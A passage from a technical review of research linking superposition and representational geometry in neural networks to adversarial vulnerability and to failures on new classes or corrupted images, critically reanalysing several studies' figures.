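Reconstruction has no sharp line between right and wrong, so it is hard to say when an attack has succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which the correct answer is exactly defined. The set-up resembles the four-feature example in the previous section, but the network learns its weights, and several input numbers may be evidence for the same class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network classifies more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class, which is recalculated from the altered input.

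The researchers used projected gradient descent to search for attacks of length at most 0.2, and compared the successful ones with the direction that the formula predicts. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged 0. Adding offsets and a cut-off at the output left the two larger networks' results unchanged. Search methods that don't use exact gradients found attacks that were less aligned with the predicted direction. In the largest network, the average cosine was 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from small trial changes and 0.55 for a random search.

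In 2026 a group of independent researchers repeated the experiments. Their cosines rounded to 1.00 at all three sizes, which they attributed to letting the search continue after the network's answer first changed. They also compared the searched attacks with random directions that happened to succeed. This is a fairer baseline because any successful attack has to push the activation towards a class boundary, and so will partly match the formula. The cosines for these random directions averaged 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three networks, well below those for the searched attacks.

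The match confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about whether superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the gradient of the margin between two classes is the predicted direction, so a gradient-based search should find it. In the replication, attacks on networks with a dimension for every class matched the formula just as well but failed to produce errors.

### Removing the overlap

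The 1,000 failed attacks mentioned earlier were on networks with a dimension for every class, where the directions end up at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues then held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly after an attack of length up to 0.2, alongside the replication's figures.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
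|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily with crowding in all four columns, but the replication's figures differ from the original's, by almost 20 points for six classes in two dimensions. The replicators attribute their higher figures in two dimensions to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They attribute most of their lower figures in five dimensions to a stronger search, with random starting points and several restarts. The original paper describes those restarts, but its released code omits them. The replication does not clearly support a secondary claim by Stevinson and colleagues, who report that a wider layer is more robust for the same number of classes per dimension. In the replication, the wider layer is clearly more robust only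 at four classes per dimension. The two widths are level at three, and the narrower layer does better at one and two.

Robust accuracy in the first row is below 100% even without compression, despite the 1,000 failed attacks. The errors may come from inputs that the network already got wrong, or from attacks that also changed the correct class, which the stricter definition of success excludes.

A weakness of this design is that adding classes brings the second-highest class score closer to the highest on a typical input, so a network should become easier to fool even with no overlap. The original results suggest this: without compression, robust accuracy is 98.7% with two classes and 92.0% with five. But the number of classes can't account for most of the decline. Robust accuracy is 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. The same two settings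 give 70.5% and 18.7% in the replication.

Shi and colleagues raise a related objection to the control in which 1,000 attacks failed. The control removes superposition by giving the network enough dimensions for every class, so it cannot show what would happen if a network of fixed width stored more features than dimensions without interference. The linear networks in this task cannot do this.

Two further results avoid these problems because they compare features within one network. In the first, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. In the second, the replicators attacked every pair of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often on pairs whose directions interfered more. The training data, the width and the number of classes are the same for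 every pair in a network, so they can't explain the difference. Of all the toy results, this one bears most directly on whether geometry can predict errors, because someone who had only the weights could have ranked the pairs by risk before running any attack.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

In theory, the same attacks work best on networks whose features have the same angles between them. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this explains why attacks transfer between networks. They varied how often classes appeared together in the training data, which affects how freely a network can arrange the classes' features.

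They used three kinds of data. In the first, every input number was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

With independent data, the networks could put the classes in almost any order, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Paired data fixed the angle within each pair but little else, and 33% transferred. The ring data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred. In the replication, the transfer rate was again lowest for independent data and highest for the ring, though the figures for the paired and ring data differed from the original ones.

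The networks behind the 5% figure learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet an attack on one was almost useless against another. So sharing a task and a degree of compression is not enough for attacks to transfer. The 98% figure is harder to interpret, because the ring also determines which classes compete on a typical input, and this could help attacks transfer whatever the angles are.

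The similarity between two networks also depends on their size. The researchers measured it by correlating the networks' lists of angles between classes. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation was 0.18 with independent data, 0.47 with paired data and 0.92 with the ring. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Pairing the classes barely constrained their arrangement in the larger network, so weak correlations in the data might do little to make attacks transfer between large networks.

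### When correlated features merge

Stevinson and colleagues explain the shared arrangements by interference avoidance, in which features that are often active together move to right angles. The replicators found that this depends on the layer's width. They gradually raised the probability that one feature in a pair was active when the other was. The paired features stayed close to right angles in wide layers, but in the narrowest layers they moved towards each other until each pair shared a single axis, leaving about three directions in all.

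Elhage and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in their reconstruction networks, which put correlated features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, a network stored only one combination of two correlated features, the one that varied most (roughly their sum), and discarded their difference.

Merging is worse than ordinary interference for someone reading the features, because once the difference between two features is gone, no readout, whatever its direction, can show which one is present. The errors appear when one feature occurs without the other, as in the theoretical case of two features that share a dimension, and a test on familiar data would not reveal them.

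### Features supplied by the experimenter

These experiments can measure overlap exactly because the experimenter supplies the features. Each input number is a feature or a piece of evidence for a class, and a single matrix maps it into the narrow layer. An attacker can therefore raise any feature by any amount. In an image classifier, the attacker controls pixels, and many layers of computation separate the pixels from a feature such as "dog's snout". Some of the most harmful feature combinations in activation space may be impossible to produce with a small change to the image.

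The classification task is also of limited use for studying feature errors because its features are the classes themselves, so a wrong readout is almost the same event as a wrong answer. Only the reconstruction networks show errors in individual features, but for these the researchers mostly reported total reconstruction error, which does not distinguish false alarms from misses.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in a network with enough dimensions to keep its features separate, that weakness may not be superposition.

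The toy studies also focus on attacks and largely do not test natural distribution shift. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) offers a first comparison. It examines a trained transformer that follows routes through a street map and stores the intersections in superposition. Unusual routes, such as forced detours, weaken the signal for the current intersection and add noise, so the feature for a wrong intersection can become the most active. The model may then choose a turn that does not exist. Weakening the signal and adding noise reproduced the failure on routes where the model had tracked its position correctly. Errors were more often harmless when the wrong intersection's feature overlapped strongly with the correct one, because such intersections tend to allow the same turns.

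## Image classifiers under adversarial attack

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlaps still shape attacks when the attacker controls only pixels. They used the last layer of a real classifier, the only place where the feature directions don't have to be estimated, because the class directions and their overlaps can be read from the weights.

### Predicting which classes an attack disturbs

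The researchers trained vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the last layer to force the class directions to overlap. On CIFAR-10, narrowing the bottleneck from 10 dimensions to 2 raised the average size of the overlap between two class directions from 0.12 to 0.61.

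Suppose an attack δ changes the network's answer from class s to class t. For each class j, the researchers calculate two numbers:

predicted push = wⱼ · (wₜ − wₛ)

measured push = gⱼ · δ

Here wⱼ is the direction of class j, and gⱼ is the gradient of its score, which points along the pixel change that raises that score fastest. The predicted push depends only on the last layer's weights, so it can be computed before an attack. One attack that changed an image's predicted class from "truck" to "car" also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", consistent with the overlaps between the class directions.

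A successful attack has to push towards t and away from s, so those two classes would match the prediction in any network. The researchers therefore leave them out and correlate the two lists of numbers over the remaining classes. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for attacks that change each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps. It also includes results for ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-18.

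| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation, transformer | Clean accuracy, transformer (%) | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7 | 0.80 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0 | 0.69 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4 | 0.46 | 96.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3 | 0.33 | 97.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the transformer's correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

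The baseline for these correlations should be above zero, because any successful attack has to move the bottleneck activation at least partly along wₜ − wₛ, and the two lists match perfectly if it moves exactly that way. If ten class directions were spread evenly around a circle, a movement chosen at random from those that favour t over s would give an average correlation of about 0.64. The same rough calculation gives about 0.18 in 20 dimensions, so the 0.61 on CIFAR-100 is better evidence than the 0.89 on CIFAR-10. The low values for wide bottlenecks are also hard to interpret, because when the class directions are nearly at right angles, almost every predicted push is close to zero and there is little variation to correlate.

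The pattern is probably not limited to badly damaged networks like the transformer at the tightest setting, where clean accuracy is 58.7%, because it also appears in ResNet-50. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, ResNet-50 still classifies 94.5% of clean images correctly, and the correlation is 0.80. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy stays at about 83% at every width, while the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.38 as the bottleneck narrows. Lost accuracy can't explain that rise, although a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation between classes unexplained.

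Ordinary classifiers have no such bottleneck, but weight decay can produce a similar effect. The researchers trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a 384-dimensional final activation and varying amounts of weight decay. They defined effective dimension as the number of principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along them) needed to capture 95% of the variance. As weight decay increased, effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Most of the rise came between 12 and 8 dimensions, which is about where there are too few dimensions for each of the ten classes to have a separate direction.

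### Whether attacks need the overlap

A high correlation means that the overlaps predict the shape of an attack, not how often attacks succeed. The success rates look very different from those of the toy networks, where removing the overlap stopped the attacks. In a matching set of transformer runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Clean accuracy was much higher with ten dimensions, so attacks made about 85% of the correct answers wrong there, compared with 80% in the narrowest network.

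Stevinson and colleagues reasonably argue from these figures that attacks do not succeed merely because compression weakens the network. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on noisy and blurred images fell along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The same figures also show that reducing the overlap in the last layer gives almost no protection. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control, might still be responsible, or the attacks might exploit something other than overlap. Because of this second possibility, the researchers call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

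The arrangement of the classes also depends on how the network learned them. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points developed very similar overlaps, such as "cat" close to "dog". But when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on 14 million other images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses, so nothing would favor one order in a network that confuses almost none. If so, last-layer overlaps are less likely to explain why attacks transfer between strong pretrained classifiers.

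Studies that measure robustness directly tend to find that networks with a lower effective dimension are harder to attack. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), adversarial training lowered the effective dimensionality of image classifiers by 23 to 30% on average, and networks with lower values were generally more robust. The weight-decay researchers warn that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities, and their result might suggest that a lower effective dimension makes networks easier to attack. Their result is compatible with the robustness findings because it concerns the shape of attacks rather than their success.

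Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, using a method designed to control the geometry. They trained small networks one layer at a time. At each layer they set a target for the ratio between two averages, the distance between images of different classes and the distance between images of the same class. Under attack, these networks lost accuracy more slowly than conventionally trained ones. Their activations also became lower-dimensional from layer to layer, as measured by how evenly the variance spread over the principal components.

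The average activations of different classes stayed roughly at right angles to each other. This may explain why low dimension did no harm, since ten classes need only about ten directions. But Ren and colleagues relied mainly on a one-step gradient attack and random noise. Their networks use units whose gradients shrink towards zero when the input is large, which can make a one-step attack fail even when a stronger one would succeed.

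### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

The class directions in the last layer are only a few of a network's features. Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in the earlier layers of ResNet18. They used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with four levels of adversarial training, from none to strong. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of four stages of each network, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time. For a given number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

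The researchers interpret the autoencoder's lower reconstruction error on robust networks as a sign that these networks have less superposition. With more superposition, a network has more features in total, more of them are active on a typical image, and the feature directions are closer together, which makes them harder for an autoencoder to tell apart. All three effects should raise the reconstruction error, and the researchers could not think of another change that would lower it.

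Adversarial training could also lower the autoencoder's error without reducing superposition, by making the network represent fewer features at once. For example, two layers could each give every feature its own perpendicular direction, so that neither layer has any superposition. If each image activates 8 features in the first layer and 100 in the second, an autoencoder with 8 active entries can reconstruct the first layer exactly but has to leave out most of the active features in the second.

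There is some evidence that adversarial training makes a network represent fewer features. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made better predictions than an ordinary one from a photograph reduced to its ten strongest components, which keep the broad structure and lose the fine detail. A network that ignores fine detail has less to represent. The lower effective dimensionality reported in *Complexity Matters* is also consistent with this, because activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to rebuild from a few entries. However, reconstruction would also become easier if the network kept all its features and squeezed them into fewer dimensions, and in that case the features would overlap more.

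Bereska and colleagues' feature counts provide another test of the conclusion. The counts rose or fell after adversarial training, depending on the task and the network. The researchers calculated each autoencoder entry's share of the total activity, then converted the shares into an effective number of features. This number is 100 if 100 entries are equally active and close to 1 if a single entry dominates. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the number in the early layers and raised it sharply in the deeper ones. In smaller networks, it raised the number on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

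This measurement and the ImageNet result may both be correct, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the smaller networks had fewer features when the task was harder. But the effective number of features does not measure the angles between them, so neither study directly observed whether interference fell. It is also unclear which activations Gorton and Lewis used, because they list stage widths of 256 to 2,048, but the last stage of a standard ResNet18 has a width of 512.

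Their autoencoders also give a more direct view of what an attack does. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 entries on average, and images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 351. An attack through interference should produce this pattern, but the attacked activations may instead be unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, so that it uses many poorly fitting entries to describe them. A one-step attack raised the number only to 128, perhaps because it exploits interference less effectively.

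The sparse autoencoders seem to capture what makes attacks work. Stevinson and colleagues took images that had fooled a vision transformer trained in the style of CLIP and replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. At three of the four layers they tested, this corrected only 1 or 2% of the answers. At the last layer it corrected 11%, but it also made 14% of the answers on clean images wrong. The reconstruction therefore preserved most of the harmful change, so researchers can look for that change among the autoencoder's entries.

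### Non-robust features

An older explanation of adversarial examples does not depend on how a network stores its features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using these features, and an attacker can then alter them without changing what a person sees.

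In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers trained a network on adversarially altered images with the wrong labels. For example, they would change a photograph of a dog slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, but a new network trained on it classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The visible dog could not have taught the network to recognise cats, so the alterations must have contained information about real cats.

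Gorton and Lewis interpret the perturbation differently, as a mixture of many useful features that interfere with one another, and suggest that the new network learns those features from it. But if the perturbation activates a "grass" feature only because "grass" overlaps with "cat" in the first network, learning about grass should not help a second network recognise cats. The explanation is more plausible if the two networks have similar overlaps or if the perturbation also contains real evidence of a cat. The linear theory allows for such evidence, since half the change in the margin in the earlier four-feature example came from the inputs of the two competing classes. Because both accounts allow an attack to carry real evidence, the mislabelling experiment can't distinguish between them.

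The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network represents the pattern. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment fits the Ilyas account slightly better, because accuracy under attack barely changed when the last-layer overlaps shrank and the data stayed the same. The result doesn't rule out their own account, because overlaps in earlier layers could still make features fragile.

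An adversarial attack does not always cause a feature error. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a car, and the network's fur feature becomes active. If the alteration added a faint fur texture, the activation is correct, and the network's mistake is giving it too much weight. If the feature became active only through interference from unrelated features, the activation itself is wrong. Telling these cases apart would require labels for what the alteration contains, and people cannot label patterns they cannot see.

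The two accounts may also describe parts of the same process. In Elimadi's toy network, the weak features that adversarial training dropped were meant to represent non-robust features, so losing such features may be what reduces superposition.

### When accuracy and geometry rank defences differently

Accuracy under attack shows whether the answer changed but not how far the activations moved. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured both in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Three of the networks had ordinary training. The other 45 trained against one of three attacks, at one of five strengths. All three attacks take a single step along the gradient, but they scale it differently:

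- The sign attack changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full limit.
- The length attack fixes the length of the whole change.
- The maximum attack changes the most sensitive pixel by the full limit and the others in proportion to their gradients.

The researchers plotted the last hidden layer's activations for 1,000 clean images and their attacked versions in a single three-dimensional map designed to keep nearby points close together. They measured how far the attack moved each image, as a fraction of the typical distance between two clean images, and checked whether each attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours still included its clean version.

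The networks trained on the maximum attack appeared to be the most robust when each network was scored on the attack it had trained against, but they were the least stable of the defended networks by the geometric measures. At the second-highest strength, their activations moved by an average of 15% of the typical distance, and only 55% of attacked images kept their clean version among the ten nearest neighbours.

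The figures below, also for the second-highest strength, suggest that the reversal comes mostly from unequal tests.

| Attack used in training | Average length of that attack | Accuracy lost to that attack (points) | Accuracy lost to the sign attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1.33 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Length | 0.76 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Maximum | 0.32 | 8.9 | 37.8 |

The maximum attack makes much smaller changes than the other two, so a network tested only on this attack has an easier test. When all the networks face the same attack at any of the three highest strengths, those trained on the maximum attack also rank last in accuracy among the defended networks, whichever attack is used. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the tests differ in difficulty and present geometry as a way around the problem. Testing every network on the same attacks would also solve it and would not require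 a map.

A smaller mismatch between activation movement and accuracy loss remains even when the attack is the same. Under the strongest sign attack, the ordinary networks' activations moved by 0.41 of the typical distance and their accuracy fell by 86 points. In the networks trained on the maximum attack, the activations moved by 0.30 and accuracy fell by 72 points. Average distance ignores direction, and a short movement across the boundary between two classes causes more errors than a long one parallel to it. To predict errors, a geometric measure would need to compare the movement with the directions that the network uses to classify images.

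### How far linear predictions hold

The push measured in the transformer experiments relies on a gradient calculated at the original image, so it is accurate only if the activation keeps moving in proportion to the change in the pixels. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested this assumption in a range of image networks. They changed each image in 2,048 random directions, by 17 different amounts, and measured the squared distance the activation moved. They then divided the average squared distance by the value predicted from the gradients at the original image.

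In every trained network, the ratio of actual to predicted activation movement started near 1, rose as the changes became larger, then peaked and fell. Networks with random weights showed no such peak, nor did those trained on random labels or pure noise. The departure from linearity therefore seems to come from learning real structure in the images.

Adversarial training moved the peak to changes 10 to 30 times as large, mainly because the predicted squared movement fell by a factor of about 2,000. Under very small changes, the activations of the robust networks therefore moved only about 1/45 as far as they did without adversarial training. In these networks, gradients at the original image give a reasonable guide to the amount of movement over a wider range of change sizes. The ratio doesn't show whether the gradients also predict the direction of movement.

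Szymkowiak and colleagues used random directions, so their results cannot show how large an attack can be before linear predictions fail. An attack uses the directions in which the network is most sensitive, so it may leave the linear range at a smaller size. When Stevinson and colleagues quadrupled the permitted pixel change in their transformer tests on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.78 with two dimensions but rose from 0.16 to 0.30 with ten.

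### Reliance on a few dominant features

Vulnerability might also depend on how many features a decision rests on. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, based on classifiers of simulated particle collisions. The inputs are measurements such as momentum. The attacks stayed within the measurement uncertainty and were penalised for visibly changing the overall distribution of each measurement. For the smallest classifier, a second network trained to tell attacked collisions from originals did no better than guessing.

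The smallest of the three classifiers has about 7,000 parameters and takes 12 summary measurements as input. The other two, a graph network with about 100,000 parameters and a transformer with about 400,000, take many individual particle tracks. Under attack, the AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.815 for the smallest, from 0.704 to 0.692 for the graph network and from 0.668 to 0.658 for the transformer. Flek and colleagues suggest that the smallest classifier's AUROC fell most because it depends on a few dominant features, whereas the larger ones base their decisions on many inputs, so small changes to each have less effect.

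The comparison only weakly supports this idea. The smallest classifier started with the largest advantage over guessing. It lost about 8% of that advantage, while the others each lost about 6% of theirs, and the uncertainty in the larger networks' figures could account for the difference. The classifiers also perform different tasks, and the attacks on the transformer had different limits. Simple rules based on a few thresholds lost almost nothing, although they rely on even fewer quantities, but the researchers designed the attacks to fool the networks, not the rules. A better test would train networks on the same task and vary only how widely each one spreads its decision over the inputs.

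## Image classifiers on new classes and corrupted images

A classifier can also fail on images that nobody has tampered with, if they show unfamiliar things or are degraded by noise or fog. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures from the training classes alone. They measured the shape formed by each class's activations in the last hidden layer, which the network uses to compute its class scores.

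### The shape of a class

Photographs of different dogs give slightly different activations, so the activations for one class form a cloud of points. To measure how easy it is to tell two clouds apart, Chou and colleagues consider projecting both onto a random subspace with only a few dimensions and ask whether a flat boundary can still separate them. They write N for the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. Clouds that are easy to separate have a low N, which depends on the clouds as follows:

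N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, two when comparing a pair. The other three quantities describe the clouds, giving most weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary:

- D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies.
- R, the effective radius, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin.
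- Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a network shrinks its clouds without making them correspondingly easier to separate.

If D is 10, R is 1 and Ψ is 0.9 for a pair of classes, N is 20/1.8, or about 11. If further training halves D and changes nothing else, N also halves, so the two classes become easier to separate. If Ψ halves as well, N returns to about 11, and the classes occupy fewer dimensions but are no easier to separate than before.

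### Compressed classes and new tasks

Chou and colleagues trained five families of image network on CIFAR-10, using many combinations of learning rate, weight decay, starting point and training algorithm. Every network correctly classified over 99% of its training images and between 88% and 95% of its test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. In some runs they used ImageNet classes instead.

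Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely in their performance on the new classes. Those with lower effective dimension and lower utility did worse, and this held across network families, sizes and training algorithms. These two shape measures predicted performance about as well when computed on training images as on test images, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it only weakly and inconsistently.

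A simpler measure, the participation ratio, was also a strong predictor. It is the square of the sum of a cloud's variances along its principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 3 for a cloud that varies equally in three directions and not at all in others.

Compression plausibly hurts performance on new classes because it removes differences within the original ones. A network that maps every image of a truck to nearly the same point can separate trucks from cars very well, but its activations carry little information about whether a truck is a pickup or a fire engine, and a new classifier trained on them cannot recover distinctions the network has discarded.

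Higher effective dimension goes with better transfer only among trained networks of similar accuracy. Networks with random weights have a very high effective dimension but transfer poorly. The sweep also doesn't establish whether compression causes poor transfer, because learning rate and weight decay could affect the shape of the clouds and the quality of transfer separately, and the shape was never changed with everything else held fixed.

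### Choosing between pretrained networks

PyTorch offers two releases of trained weights for each of 20 image networks, and the second always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted which release would transfer better to nine other image datasets: pets, flowers, food, wild species, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. They chose the release with both higher effective dimension and higher utility, and made no prediction if either difference was within measurement error.

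They write that 15 networks had a prediction, but their table lists 14, which gives 126 comparisons. The prediction was right in 92 of them, or 73%. They report that choosing the release with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure appears to cover all 20 networks, because 67 out of 180 gives the exact percentage they report and no whole number out of 126 does. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%.

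The gap makes the geometric rule look better than it is. Choosing by accuracy always means choosing the second release, and the second releases transferred badly. Always choosing the first release would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule made that same choice for 13 of the 14 networks and was right in only seven more comparisons, all from the remaining network, WideResNet-50. Eight of the 14 networks belong to a single family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent.

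A better argument for the rule comes from the six networks for which it made no prediction. If the 37% does cover all 20 networks, the second release won 27 of the 54 comparisons on those six. So the geometry seems to have distinguished the networks for which the choice of release mattered from those on which the two releases performed about equally well.

The table shows some of the pairs.

| Network | Effective dimension, first and second release | ImageNet accuracy, first and second release (%) | Correct predictions out of 9 |
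|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y 1.6GF | 11.06, 8.60 | 77.95, 80.88 | 8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48, 9.14 | 78.31, 82.28 | 7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9.19, 10.59 | 78.47, 81.60 | 8 |
| Vision transformer, base | 9.56, 8.86 | 81.87, 85.30 | 7 |
| Vision transformer, large | 9.56, 6.49 | 85.15, 88.06 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, huge | 9.89, 8.32 | 85.71, 88.55 | 1 |

The rule failed on the two largest vision transformers, which are also the most accurate networks in the test. The large one has the biggest drop in effective dimension of all 14 pairs, so even a large drop does not guarantee a correct prediction. The failures may have occurred because the two releases of these transformers were also trained differently. The first release adds a linear classifier for ImageNet to a fixed pretrained network, while the second continues training the whole network on ImageNet. Three transformers are too few to tell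 whether this difference, their size or something else caused the failures.

The errors also cluster by task. Ten of the 34 wrong predictions concern the pet collection, where the second release was usually slightly more accurate. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so telling pets apart is close to what these networks learned in training. For RegNet Y 1.6GF, switching to the second release raised accuracy on pets from 92.3 to 93.1% but lowered it on aircraft from 42.8 to 25.9%. Compression therefore seems to reduce accuracy most on tasks that need distinctions the networks did not have to learn for ImageNet.

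Similar measures can be used in place of effective dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues tried several, alone and in pairs, and the predictions were right 62 to 76% of the time. One release's advantage over the other shrank when they retrained the whole network on the new task instead of training only a linear classifier.

### Corrupted images

Class shape no longer predicts performance reliably when images are corrupted. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on a version of the same test set with noise, fog, pixelation and similar damage. The labels stay the same, so each network could use its original classifier. Accuracy on the uncorrupted test set was now the best predictor, although not for every kind of damage, and the shape measures showed different patterns for different corruptions. The published results cover six of the 19 corruption types in the collection.

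A classifier for new classes needs information that the original task may not have required, and compression removes such information. Classifying corrupted images requires no new information, but the existing readouts must stay stable as the image gets worse. Measuring how clean images vary reveals little about that stability, so no geometric measurement in the study reliably predicts failure under this kind of shift. Corrupted images are also closer to a test of feature errors, since most of the properties in the picture are still there.

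Networks with low effective dimension tended to be more robust to attacks. Networks selected for high dimension to improve transfer might not cope better with noise or attacks.

### Shortcut features

Chou and colleagues suggest that low effective dimension and utility indicate reliance on shortcut features, which predict the label in training but aren't part of what the label means. In the earlier example of cows photographed on grass, the grass is the shortcut. A network that relies on a few such cues would use a small set of features, and its class clouds would vary in few directions.

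The experiments don't test this explanation directly. The researchers didn't identify or remove a shortcut in any of these networks, or check whether the images that the new classifiers got wrong had anything in common. They list that last check as future work. They also define features by how they affect the separation of classes, without assigning them to particular directions, so the method cannot show that a "grass" feature exists or that it fired wrongly.

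The test with new classes is also a poor match for the cow example. A cow on a beach belongs to a familiar class, but the usual correlation between cows and grass is broken, and the network's own classifier gets it wrong. In the transfer test, researchers replace that classifier with one trained on the new classes. A network could do badly on this test without using any shortcut, because it discarded details that didn't matter for its original ten classes. A network could also use both grass and the cow's shape, have a fairly high effective dimension, and still misclassify the cow on the beach. Feature contamination, in which background features enter a neuron's weights without predicting the label, would be even harder to detect from the size of a class cloud.

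Researchers could test the explanation by training networks on images with a known shortcut, varying how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, and measuring whether effective dimension falls as the networks come to rely on it.

### Two measures called effective dimension

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) also reports that networks with a higher effective dimension tend to perform better. Across 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet, the correlation between output effective dimension and ImageNet accuracy was 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters. This study and that of Chou and colleagues measure different things, so its result does not directly support theirs.

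Yadav calculates one participation ratio from the activations of all images, ignoring their labels, whereas Chou and colleagues measure variation within each class. The two measures differ clearly in neural collapse, a state that networks can approach late in training, when the activations for each class converge on a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. With ten classes of equal size, the variation within each class is then zero, but the pooled participation ratio is 9, because ten evenly spaced points span nine dimensions equally. A fully collapsed network can therefore score well on Yadav's measure while having none of the variation that Chou and colleagues found useful.

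This may also explain why Yadav's relationship changes direction. Among eight text encoders trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, those with a lower effective dimension were more accurate (correlation −0.96). Perfectly separated points for two classes span one dimension, and the most accurate encoder had an effective dimension of 1.27. On a task with three classes, where the limit would be 2, the best of four encoders had 1.89. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 999, so better separation would tend to raise the effective dimension.

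An experiment with added noise confirms that a high effective dimension is not good in itself. When Yadav added noise to the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension rose from 9.8 to about 229 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Random noise spreads in every direction, so it adds dimensions without adding information. Yadav takes this as evidence that geometry causes accuracy, but noise damages the activations in many ways, and the change in dimension could be a side effect.

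The two studies also predict different outcomes. Yadav relates dimension to accuracy on familiar classes, while Chou and colleagues compare how well similarly accurate networks transfer.

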